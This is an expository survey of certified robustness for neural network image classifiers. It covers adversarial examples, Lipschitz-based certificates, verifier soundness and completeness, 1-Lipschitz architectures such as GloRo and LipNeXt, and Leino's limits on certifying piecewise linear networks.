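# Certified robustness bounds for classifiers and the limits of linear-region guarantees

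## What a robustness certificate says

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. A neural network classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for one trained classifier and one input, no change to the input smaller than a stated size can alter the output. Researchers began to look for such proofs in the 2010s, after finding that changes too small for a person to notice could make otherwise accurate networks misclassify inputs.

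*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered in this way. For every network and image they tried, the researchers found a barely visible change that produced a wrong label. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled every picture in a varied set as an ostrich after an average change of about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left about half of a sample correctly classified, while deliberately chosen changes of about 0.06 left none. Testing with random noise, however long it runs, therefore gives little information about the worst case. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial perturbations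 as small, worst-case changes, chosen deliberately because they do the most harm.

### The smallest change that alters the decision

Let $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ be the scores for the $K$ classes and let $c$ be the class with the highest score on the input $x$. The margin over a rival class $j$ is $m_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$, which is positive for every rival. A perturbation $\delta$, added to $x$, alters the decision once it pushes at least one of these margins down to zero. The minimal perturbation is the size of the smallest $\delta$ that does so:

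$$\Delta_p(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{j \neq c} m_j(x+\delta) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in C.$$

Here $C$ is the set of admissible inputs, such as images whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) state the problem in this form in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* and point out that it is in general non-convex, so a search can end at a locally minimal perturbation that is much larger than the smallest one.

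The subscript $p$ stands for the norm, the rule for measuring size. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The two norms can rank the same changes differently. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.1 has ℓ∞ size 0.1 but ℓ2 size 2.8. Changing one pixel by 0.9 has size 0.9 in both norms, which makes it the larger change in ℓ∞ and the smaller one in ℓ2. An ℓ2 guarantee of 2.8 on such an image covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.1, so two certified radii can be compared directly only if they use the same norm.

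The dual norm determines how far a bounded perturbation can move a weighted sum. If $w$ is a vector of weights and $\delta$ is a perturbation of size at most ε in the $p$-norm, the maximum of $w \cdot \delta$ is $\varepsilon \|w\|_q$, where the $q$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm and $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values, because an attacker who can shift every feature by ε will shift each one in the direction that increases the sum, and the effects add up.

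### Enclosing an unknown number

Researchers normally cannot compute $\Delta_p(x)$ exactly for a neural network of useful size, so they bound it from both sides. A certificate gives a lower bound, a perturbation size below which the decision provably holds. An attack searches for adversarial examples, and each one it finds gives an upper bound, since the smallest perturbation that changes the decision cannot be larger than one that already does.

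*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compares a fast certificate with the exact minimum perturbation on an MNIST network small enough, at 20 units per layer, for a slow exact solver. The results are averages over 100 test images, each with a randomly drawn wrong class as the target. In the ℓ∞ norm, the certificate was 0.031, about 40 per cent of the exact minimum of 0.078, while the best attack needed 0.081, about 4 per cent more than the minimum. The exact solver was not feasible for a network with 1,024 units per layer, so the true minimum there is known only to lie between the best certificate, about 0.034, and the attack's 0.129.

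The small network also shows why neither a failed attack nor a failed certificate settles whether a decision is robust. If its averages described a single image, the attack would miss an adversarial example that exists at size 0.079, and the certificate would fail to cover size 0.05, where the decision is stable.

An attack can miss an adversarial example because it checks only a tiny fraction of the possible perturbations, usually by following the slope of the classifier's scores. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduce an attack that moves step by step towards the nearest apparent boundary, and they state that it may not find the smallest perturbation. A failed attack at radius ε therefore does not show that the model is safe at ε (*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, 2022). Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating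 Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that several published defences looked strong until someone tried an attack tailored to them.

A method can also fail to certify an input at which the classifier is robust. Most methods replace the network's exact behaviour with a simpler set that contains it, then check whether that larger set includes a changed decision. If it does, the network itself may or may not be able to produce that decision. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), therefore gives two possible explanations for "not verified": either the classifier is vulnerable at that input, or the method is too loose to show that it isn't. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) measures how many inputs remain unresolved, using "certification gap" for the share of correctly classified inputs that neither a certificate nor an attack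 settles at radius ε.

An outsider can check the bound from a successful attack by running the classifier on the altered input. The bound from a certificate is harder to check because it requires trusting a proof and the program that carries it out, and the proofs generally assume exact real numbers, which computers round.

### Soundness, completeness and two accuracies

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius ε and tries to prove that the network's decision cannot change within the norm ball, the set of all points within distance ε of the input. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim, so even a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every claim with either a proof or an adversarial example. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, treats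 soundness as a requirement for any valid certification procedure and completeness as optional, as the field does in practice.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to resolve every input only if it has enough time. Tjeng and colleagues, whose verifier is complete, stopped it after 1,200 seconds on an input unless they noted otherwise. They observe that under a time limit a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some inputs unresolved. The practical difference is that a complete verifier can resolve more inputs if given more time. Some other methods are sound only with a certain probability. Li and colleagues call a verifier probabilistic if, on a vulnerable input, it withholds the certificate with a probability such as 99.9 per cent.

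A verifier that returns yes or no at a given ε can also produce a certified radius through binary search over ε.

So far everything concerns one input. To describe a classifier, researchers run the same procedure over a test set and report a share. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that a verifier certifies at ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right after a given set of attacks within ε. The true robust accuracy lies between them:

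$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust accuracy}.$$

A better verifier can raise a classifier's certified accuracy, and a better attack can lower its measured accuracy under attack, without any change to the network.

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives an early example of wide bounds on accuracy under attack. Its MNIST network misclassified 4.2 per cent of unaltered test images, and the certificate guaranteed that no attack with ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.1 could raise the error above 35 per cent. From these numbers alone, the network's accuracy under attack could have been anywhere from 65 per cent, the certified accuracy, to 95.8 per cent. For a different MNIST classifier at the same radius, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38 per cent of the test images and a certificate for all the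 rest, which gave the first exact value for error under attack.

Papers use different names for these quantities. Tjeng and colleagues write "adversarial accuracy" for the true share, Leino writes "verified robust accuracy" for the certified one, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share that a verifier certifies, which is nearly the reverse of the usage here. A number under any of these names is hard to interpret without knowing whether it came from a proof or an attack.

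### One input, one network

A certificate applies only to one input and one set of weights. A radius of 0.1 around one photograph of a stop sign implies nothing about a photograph of the same sign taken a metre further left, which may be far away in pixel space. Further training changes the classifier's scores, so the certificate has to be recomputed.

A certificate's guarantee holds inside its ball regardless of what caused the perturbation. As Hein and Andriushchenko stress, this includes perturbations from every method of generating adversarial examples, even methods not yet invented, as well as noise or a faulty sensor.

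A robustness certificate does not show whether the classifier's decision is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes a model that is confidently wrong at some input; the certificate then guarantees that it remains wrong in the same way throughout the neighbourhood. Certifying correctness in deployment would require the true label, and a system that had the label would not need a classifier. Certified accuracy therefore counts only inputs that are both certified and correctly classified, which can be checked on a test set because its labels are known. In deployment, the user receives a radius but no assurance that the predicted label is correct.

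### The linear classifier, where the bound is exact

There is one kind of classifier for which the lower and upper bounds meet at once. Suppose each score is a weighted sum of the features, $f_j(x) = w_j \cdot x + b_j$. A perturbation $\delta$ then changes the margin over class $j$ by exactly $(w_c - w_j) \cdot \delta$, wherever $x$ happens to be. By the property of the dual norm, this change can lower the margin by at most $\|\delta\|_p \, \|w_c - w_j\|_q$. The margin therefore stays positive as long as

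$$\|\delta\|_p < \frac{m_j(x)}{\|w_c - w_j\|_q}.$$

This guarantee is a certificate, and it is exact because some $\delta$ of this size reduces the margin to zero. With several rival classes, the minimal perturbation is the smallest of these ratios.

Suppose a classifier has two features, a weight difference of $(3, 4)$ and a margin of 2. In the ℓ2 norm, the dual norm is also ℓ2, the norm of $(3, 4)$ is 5, and the distance to the boundary is $2/5 = 0.4$. The perturbation that attains this distance is $(-0.24, -0.32)$, which is perpendicular to the boundary and lowers the margin by $0.72 + 1.28 = 2$. In the ℓ∞ norm, the dual norm is ℓ1, the norm of $(3, 4)$ is 7, and the distance is $2/7$, or about 0.29. The perturbation that attains it lowers both features by $2/7$, which also lowers the margin by 2.

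The class with the nearest decision boundary need not be the one with the second-highest score. If we add a rival with a margin of 3 and a weight difference of $(6, 8)$, its score is lower than the runner-up's, but its boundary is closer, at an ℓ2 distance of $3/10 = 0.3$, so it sets the bound.

The formula ignores the requirement that the altered input be a valid image. Because this requirement can only rule out perturbations, the formula is still a correct lower bound. Hein and Andriushchenko give a fast algorithm that solves the problem exactly for linear classifiers with the requirement included.

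Even a classifier whose robustness can be computed exactly can be fragile when it has many features. Suppose there are 784 features instead of two, each with a weight difference of 0.1 in absolute value, and the margin is still 2. The ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is about 0.71, but the ℓ1 norm of the weight difference is 78.4, so shifting each pixel by 0.026 in the worst-case direction is enough to change the decision. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this kind of linearity is the main reason neural networks are vulnerable, whereas earlier explanations had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting.

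Whether a classifier's robustness can be proved is thus separate from how robust it is. Brau and colleagues give the linear classifier as an example of a model that is easy to certify but may still be weak, because when its margins are small, its certificates are correct but cover only small perturbations. A network trained with heavy data augmentation may be hard to fool, yet there may be no way to prove it. The measurements of Szegedy and colleagues on MNIST are consistent with this. One of their linear classifiers and a network with two hidden layers were fooled at similar average distortions, 0.062 and 0.058, though only the linear classifier has a formula for its distance to the decision boundary.

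### Why a neural network has no such formula

The calculation worked because the weight difference was the same everywhere. In a neural network, the effect of a small change depends on the input. Most of the networks discussed here use ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so the networks are only piecewise linear. For example, suppose a network with a single input $t$ has margin $2 - t - 4\max(0, t-1)$. At $t = 0$ the margin is 2 and the slope is −1, so the linear formula gives a distance of 2. But the slope steepens at $t = 1$, and the decision flips at 1.2. If the last term were $+0.9\max(0, t-1)$ instead, the margin and slope at $t = 0$ would be the same, but the slope would flatten at $t = 1$ and the decision would flip only at 11. The linear formula applied at a single point is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the distance to the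 decision boundary. DeepFool applies the formula, moves the input, and repeats until the decision changes, so its result is an attack.

An exact answer for a ReLU network requires accounting for every linear piece within reach of the input. That problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow, and certificates have to come from other methods. One is to bound how fast the scores can change, using the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Another is to run a verifier on the network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the usual choice between complete verifiers, which split the problem into cases and work through them, and incomplete verifiers, which bound a simplified network. The incomplete verifier that needs the least computation passes an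 interval of possible values through each layer in turn. Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input, and gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

Attacks provide evidence that a classifier is not robust, and training determines how much of that evidence there is to find. In their comparison of methods, Brau and colleagues distinguish improving robustness from certifying it. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, makes the network harder to fool but certifies nothing, while formal verification certifies robustness and leaves the network unchanged.

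## Bounds from how fast the classifier's output can change

The exact formula for linear classifiers fails for a neural network because the margin's slope changes from point to point. Dividing the margin by its steepest slope anywhere near the input still gives a valid certificate, because the margin cannot fall faster than that, but the result is no longer exact. Hein and Andriushchenko proved this in 2017 and presented it as the first formal guarantee for individual inputs. The hard part is finding a bound on the slope that is both valid and small.

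### The local theorem

Suppose the scores have continuous gradients, and follow the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. Adding up the rate of change of the margin along that line gives the margin at its end:

$$m_j(x+\delta) = m_j(x) + \int_0^1 \big(\nabla f_c(x+t\delta) - \nabla f_j(x+t\delta)\big)\cdot \delta \; dt.$$

The decision can switch to class $j$ only if the left side drops to zero, so the integral has to cancel the whole margin $m_j(x)$. By the property of the dual norm, the integrand can never be lower than $-\|\delta\|_p$ times the $q$-norm of the gradient difference. Any $\delta$ that switches the decision to $j$ therefore satisfies

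$$\|\delta\|_p \;\ge\; \frac{m_j(x)}{\int_0^1 \|\nabla f_c(x+t\delta) - \nabla f_j(x+t\delta)\|_q \, dt}.$$

For a linear classifier the gradient difference is the same everywhere, and this is the exact formula again. For other classifiers the denominator depends on the path, which depends on the unknown $\delta$. Hein and Andriushchenko remove that dependence by putting the largest value in a ball of radius $R$ in place of the average along the path:

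$$L_j(x,R) = \max_{\|y-x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla f_c(y) - \nabla f_j(y)\|_q .$$

They call this the local cross-Lipschitz constant. The substitution is valid only while the path stays inside the ball, so the argument covers no perturbation larger than $R$. That is the reason for the cap in the final result. Taking the worst rival class and then the best choice of $R$ gives a certified radius of

$$\alpha = \max_{R>0}\; \min\Big\{ \min_{j\neq c} \frac{m_j(x)}{L_j(x,R)},\; R \Big\}.$$

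Suppose there is one rival class, the margin is 1, and the largest gradient difference within $R = 0.3$ is 4. The ratio of the margin to the gradient difference is 0.25, which is below the cap $R$, so the certified radius is 0.25. If the margin were 2, the ratio would be 0.5, but the certified radius would be only 0.3 because the calculation doesn't cover slopes beyond that distance.

A larger $R$ raises the cap, but it can only increase the constant, because the maximum is then taken over more points. A larger constant lowers the ratio, so the best $R$ is where the ratio equals the cap. Hein and Andriushchenko look for it by binary search. In the example with margin 1, if the constant within $R = 0.28$ is 3.5, the ratio is 0.286 and the certified radius improves to the cap, 0.28.

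A constant that holds over the whole input space needs no cap and has to be computed only once, but it can be much larger than a local one. If the global constant in the example is 32, the guarantee shrinks to 1/32, or about 0.03. Hein and Andriushchenko expect such a gap in a good classifier, because its scores are ideally almost flat over large regions and change sharply between classes. The global constant then reflects the sharp transitions, even for an input that lies far from any of them.

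The theorem uses the gradient of the difference between two scores, which can be much smaller than the gradient of either score. For a single input $t$ with scores $50t + 1$ and $49t$, the slopes add up to 99, so bounding each score separately would guarantee the decision at $t = 0$ only for changes smaller than about 0.01. The margin between the scores is $t + 1$, which has slope 1, so the decision holds for every change smaller than 1.

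### Bounding the slope over a whole ball

Applying the theorem requires a guaranteed upper bound on $L_j(x,R)$. Sampling gradients inside the ball does not provide one, because the sample can miss the steepest point, which could make the certificate false.

Hein and Andriushchenko derive such a number in the ℓ2 norm for networks with one hidden layer. Their theorem requires continuous gradients and ReLU has a kink at zero, so they use a smooth approximation, softplus, $\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha z})$ with $\alpha = 10$. Its slope $\sigma'(z)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ grows. Let $u_r$ be the input weights of hidden unit $r$ and $w_{jr}$ its weight in the score of class $j$. The squared gradient difference is a sum over all pairs of hidden units:

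$$\|\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_j(y)\|_2^2 = \sum_{r,m} \beta_{rm}\, \sigma'(u_r\cdot y)\,\sigma'(u_m\cdot y), \qquad \beta_{rm} = (w_{cr}-w_{jr})(w_{cm}-w_{jm})\, u_r\cdot u_m .$$

Within the ball, $u_r \cdot y$ stays between $u_r\cdot x - R\|u_r\|_2$ and $u_r \cdot x + R\|u_r\|_2$. The bound sets both slopes to the highest values they can reach where $\beta_{rm}$ is positive, and to the lowest where $\beta_{rm}$ is negative.

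This is valid but pessimistic, because the extreme values need not all occur at the same point $y$. For example, with one input $t$ and margin $1 + \sigma(t) - \sigma(-t)$, the two softplus terms combine to exactly $t$, so the margin is $1 + t$ and the true distance to the boundary from $t = 0$ is 1. The slopes of the two units always add up to 1, so when one reaches its maximum of 0.993 within $R = 0.5$, the other is 0.007. The bound uses 0.993 for both, which gives a constant of 1.99 and a certified radius of 0.5, half the true distance.

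Hein and Andriushchenko treat kernel methods in the same way. A kernel classifier scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to all the training points, so the bound runs over pairs of training points. MNIST has 60,000 training points, which makes 3.6 billion pairs, each with its own worst case. Hein and Andriushchenko say that this bound is not very tight and leave a better one to future work.

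The technique extends in principle to deeper networks, but nearly every path through the network then needs separate treatment. A network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units has about a million pairs to bound. Adding a second hidden layer of the same size creates about a million paths from each input feature to each score, so there are about a trillion pairs of paths.

### Cross-Lipschitz regularisation and the 2017 experiments

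A large guarantee needs a large margin and small gradient differences. Ordinary training already pushes margins up. For the gradients, Hein and Andriushchenko add a penalty to the training loss, which they call cross-Lipschitz regularisation:

$$\Omega = \underset{x,\,j,\,k}{\operatorname{mean}}\; \big\|\nabla (f_j - f_k)(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The mean is over all training inputs $x$, with $j$ and $k$ each ranging over all classes. Adding the same function to every score changes neither the penalty nor the decision. The penalty uses gradients only at the training points, while the theorem depends on gradients throughout a ball, so a small penalty makes a good guarantee more likely but does not ensure one.

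Hein and Andriushchenko tested networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 softplus units on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and a set of German traffic signs, all with the ℓ2 norm. On MNIST, the guarantee from the global constant averaged 69 per cent of the local guarantee for a network trained without regularisation and 21 per cent for one trained with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 13 to 24 per cent across the training methods. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

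The kernel classifiers on MNIST show how far apart a certificate and an attack could be:

| Regularisation of the kernel classifier | Test error | Average change the attack needed (ℓ2) | Average guarantee (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 |
| Standard | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 |

In Hein and Andriushchenko's results, the attack needed changes 33 to 69 times larger than the guarantee, and the true minimal perturbation could lie anywhere between the two. Cross-Lipschitz training produced the classifier that was hardest to attack, but the standard classifier had the largest guarantee. With a bound this loose, a difference of 0.013 between two guarantees is no reason to think one classifier is more robust than the other.

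They describe the two bounds for the neural networks as "not too far away" from each other. On MNIST, the cross-Lipschitz penalty improved both the guarantees and the resistance to attack, with similar or better test error. On CIFAR-10, it did not significantly improve the guarantees. On traffic signs, networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, classified much more accurately and resisted attack about as well.

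Hein and Andriushchenko also trained 32-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10. With the cross-Lipschitz penalty, their attack needed changes two to three times larger, but test accuracy was slightly worse and training was ten times slower. They had no certificates for networks of this depth, so the evidence for the improvement comes from one attack. A reviewer of their paper for the 2017 conference found the theorem's proof correct and its contribution significant, but thought the experiments uninformative because the models were very simple and the datasets small.

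### Building the constant into the network

The low opinion of global constants in 2017 came from networks whose training did nothing to hold the global constant down. Later researchers turned the problem round: they built networks whose global constant is small by design and trained them to classify well under that restriction. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, set out the usual recipe. A function is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if its outputs are never further apart than its inputs,

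$$\|f(x) - f(y)\|_2 \le \|x-y\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

Chaining two such functions gives another one, so a network is 1-Lipschitz if every one of its layers is.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of an ordinary network's layers also gives a valid bound, but it is usually far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true combined constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. Over dozens of layers, these overestimates multiply.

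Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so no direction is stretched in one layer and shrunk in the next. A ReLU unit also flattens every change on its negative side, and later 1-Lipschitz layers cannot restore what is lost. For example, the absolute value of $t$ is the sum of $\max(0,t)$ and $\max(0,-t)$, but the layer that maps $t$ to $(t,-t)$ and the layer that adds the two halves each stretch distances by up to $\sqrt2$. Scaling both down to a constant of 1 leaves $|t|/2$. Earlier research that Prach and Lampert cite showed that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks of this kind cannot represent the absolute value. The usual replacement for ReLU is MaxMin, also called MinMax, which takes two numbers and returns the larger followed by the smaller. It only reorders them, so it preserves length.

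Certifying an input then takes one forward pass. If the vector of scores is 1-Lipschitz, the difference between two of its entries has a constant of at most $\sqrt2$, the length of the vector $(1,-1)$, and the certified radius is

$$\frac{f_c(x) - \max_{j\ne c} f_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

If the top class leads the runner-up by 0.4, the certified radius is 0.283. Only the runner-up matters, because the same Lipschitz constant applies to every other class. The constant is fixed after training, and Leino describes certification as adding no computation at run time. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, needs thousands of evaluations per image.

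Most of the computation happens during training, which has to keep the matrices orthogonal as they change. One common method, skew orthogonal convolution, relies on the matrix exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix (one that changes sign when transposed) being orthogonal. It approximates the exponential with the first few terms of its series. Other methods rescale an arbitrary matrix until its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which takes less computation but shrinks some directions more than necessary.

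### From GloRo to LipNeXt

GloRo, short for "globally robust", is a training method that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021. It leaves the weights unconstrained and includes the certificate in the training objective, which rewards a low Lipschitz constant. According to Leino, they also showed that a global constant can certify as much as a local one when training controls the function. LiResNet is a later and deeper network in this line. Its training method estimates each block's constant by power iteration, a repeated matrix multiplication that converges to the largest stretch, and penalises the product of these estimates over all blocks. These methods worked on small images, but accuracy stayed low on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and making the networks larger soon stopped helping.

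Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, return to exactly orthogonal matrices and reduce the computation enough to use them in networks of one to two billion parameters. Their optimiser keeps each matrix orthogonal by multiplying it at each step by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix. When the steps are small, two to four terms of the exponential's series are enough. Truncating the series introduces small errors, so once per epoch the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. The certificate still depends on the arithmetic keeping the Lipschitz constant at 1.

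LipNeXt has no convolutions, the layers that combine neighbouring pixels in most image networks. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution applied to one channel at a time, with the image wrapped round at its edges, preserves length only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, in which case it only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images falls from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent.

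The table gives their results in per cent. All radii are ℓ2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The smallest radius, 36/255 or about 0.14, is equivalent to changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of one brightness step out of 255. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet have more classes than CIFAR-10. The generated images are extra training data made by a diffusion model.

| Dataset and training data | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
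|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 with generated images | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

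On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained two LipNeXt networks of two billion parameters each, one for radius 36/255 and one for radius 1. The first reached 57.0 per cent clean and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy. The second reached 41.0 per cent clean and 22.4 per cent certified accuracy, against 18.8 and 14.2 per cent for LiResNet. At 36/255, the gain over BRONet, an earlier orthogonal network with 86 million parameters, is smaller than the difference in size suggests. BRONet reached 37.6 per cent certified accuracy without generated images and 40.7 per cent with them, while LipNeXt used none.

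These results contradict the 2017 forecast that global constants would be useless for deep networks. They also show how much the restriction reduces accuracy. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers exceed 95 per cent clean accuracy, while LipNeXt, even with half a billion parameters and generated images, certifies only a little over half the test images at 108/255. Larger networks do not always do better. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the network with 256 million parameters certified fewer images at the two larger radii than the one with 64 million, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

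### The corner that a piecewise linear network cannot certify

Part of the remaining gap may come from the shape of the functions these networks can represent. MaxMin, like ReLU, makes a network piecewise linear. Leino proves that Lipschitz certification on such networks must fail to certify some robust inputs, even with a tight Lipschitz constant.

His smallest example has two features and a decision boundary where $\max(x_1, x_2) = 0$. One class occupies the quadrant where both features are negative, and the other occupies the remaining three, so the boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. The margin function $|\max(x_1,x_2)|$ is zero on this boundary and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The boundary point nearest to $(0.4, 0.4)$ is the origin, at a distance of $\sqrt{0.32} \approx 0.57$, so the decision there is robust at a radius of 0.5. But the margin is only 0.4, so the certificate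 guarantees a radius of only 0.4.

The points at distance 0.5 from the boundary form a quarter circle around the corner, while the points with margin 0.5 form another right angle. A piecewise linear margin function cannot have a curved level line, so its level lines can never match the quarter circle exactly. On the inner side of the corner, where both features are negative, the margin equals the distance, so the certificate is exact.

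With more dimensions the mismatch grows. Leino models a corner where $d$ perpendicular flat pieces of boundary meet and looks at the region opposite the corner, where all $d$ coordinates are positive. The certificate at radius ε fails whenever every coordinate is below ε, which describes a cube with sides of length ε. The decision is truly fragile only where the straight-line distance to the corner is below ε, which describes a piece of a ball inside that cube. The fragile share of the uncertified cube is

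$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma\left(\frac d2 + 1\right)} \cdot \frac{1}{2^d},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For $d = 2$ the share is 79 per cent, so about a fifth of the uncertified points are in fact robust. For $d = 10$ it is 0.25 per cent. The furthest uncertified point lies at distance $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ from the boundary, which for $d = 100$ is ten times the radius asked for.

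The ratio measures volume, but real images do not fill space evenly. Leino calls the calculation a thought experiment and does not measure how many flat pieces meet near the images a trained network classifies. If the corners near the data are blunt or involve few pieces, the loss is small.

The general theorem uses a weaker notion of completeness than is usual for verifiers. Leino requires only that, for each decision boundary a class of functions can produce, some function in the class has that boundary and lets the method certify every robust point. Lipschitz certification does not meet this requirement on piecewise linear networks, because no piecewise linear function with the right-angled boundary has round level lines. Using the exact local Lipschitz constant does not help. A piecewise linear network has only finitely many slopes, so its local constant either stays the same or jumps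 along the curve of points at distance ε from the boundary. When two points lie just on either side of a jump, the one with the larger constant gets too small a certified radius.

### Functions that escape the limit

The result reverses without the restriction to piecewise linear functions. Leino proves that Lipschitz certification is complete on the class of all Lipschitz functions. His proof constructs the ideal classifier for any decision boundary by giving the predicted class the score $d(x)$, the distance from $x$ to the boundary, and every other class the score 0.

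The difference between any two scores is then 1-Lipschitz. If $x$ and $x'$ get the same label, the triangle inequality shows that their distances to the boundary differ by at most $\|x-x'\|$. If they get different labels, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point $a$, and

$$d(x) + d(x') \le \|x-a\| + \|a-x'\| = \|x-x'\| .$$

The margin at $x$ equals $d(x)$ and the Lipschitz constant is 1, so the certified radius equals the true distance. In the corner example, the new score at $(0.4,0.4)$ is 0.57, so the point is certified at radius 0.5.

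So the incompleteness does not come from using a single global constant. The theorem is of limited practical help, however, because it only proves that a suitable function exists. Evaluating that function means computing the distance to the decision boundary, which is intractable for general ReLU networks. A network has to approximate the function, and the proof does not guarantee that training will find a good approximation.

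A piecewise linear network can approximate a curve with many short straight pieces, and Leino tested how many it needs. He generated two classes of points around the right-angled boundary, each point at least 0.5 from it, and trained MaxMin networks with one hidden layer using the GloRo method. Two hidden units are enough to represent the boundary, but the network trained with two units learned a blunter corner instead of the right angle. Twenty units did better but still left some points uncertified. Certified accuracy came close to 100 per cent only with 200 units, a hundred times the minimum.

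Leino is cautious about extending the factor of a hundred from two dimensions to images. He expects a further difficulty on real data, because training gives a network an incentive to round its level lines only near the training points. A test image near a similar corner elsewhere may be classified correctly and robustly and still get no certificate.

### Curved activations in practice

Leino proposes designing activation functions that are smooth, or at least curved, and that preserve length as MaxMin does. The softplus networks and Gaussian kernels of 2017 were already curved. But softplus shrinks changes much as ReLU does, so those experiments give little evidence about combining curvature with length preservation.

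Prach and Lampert, who cite Leino, made the activation more expressive but kept it piecewise linear. They start from a zigzag function of one variable that has slope −1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ and slope 1 elsewhere. It is 1-Lipschitz, yet no MaxMin network built from 1-Lipschitz layers can represent it. Such a network has to fold the line somewhere, which shrinks the distance between far-apart points by a fixed fraction, while the average slope of the zigzag between such points approaches 1. Their N-activation is a zigzag with two trainable bends, and they prove that networks of 1-Lipschitz layers with this activation can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one variable.

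Prach and Lampert compared the two activations on three datasets with three kinds of layer. The N-activation gave higher certified accuracy at radius 36/255 in seven of the nine settings, but usually by less than one percentage point. The best case on CIFAR-10 rose from 62.2 to 63.0 per cent. They conclude that limited expressiveness may not matter much in practice and that other restrictions may hold 1-Lipschitz networks back. Their result weakens the idea that a richer activation is enough, but it does not affect Leino's theorem, since a network with N-activations still has straight-edged level lines.

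LipNeXt scaled up the network. Its activation, β-Abs, replaces a chosen share of the channels with their absolute values. When that share is one half, β-Abs is as expressive as MaxMin. Hu and colleagues compared MaxMin with three settings of β-Abs and found CIFAR-10 certified accuracies at radius 36/255 between 72.5 and 73.2 per cent, but they did not test a curved activation. In scaling tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Deepening it from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4 to 26.9 per cent, with no further gain at 128 layers. Leino's account predicts that extra capacity should help, but extra capacity also helps a network learn a better boundary, and these tests do not separate the two effects.

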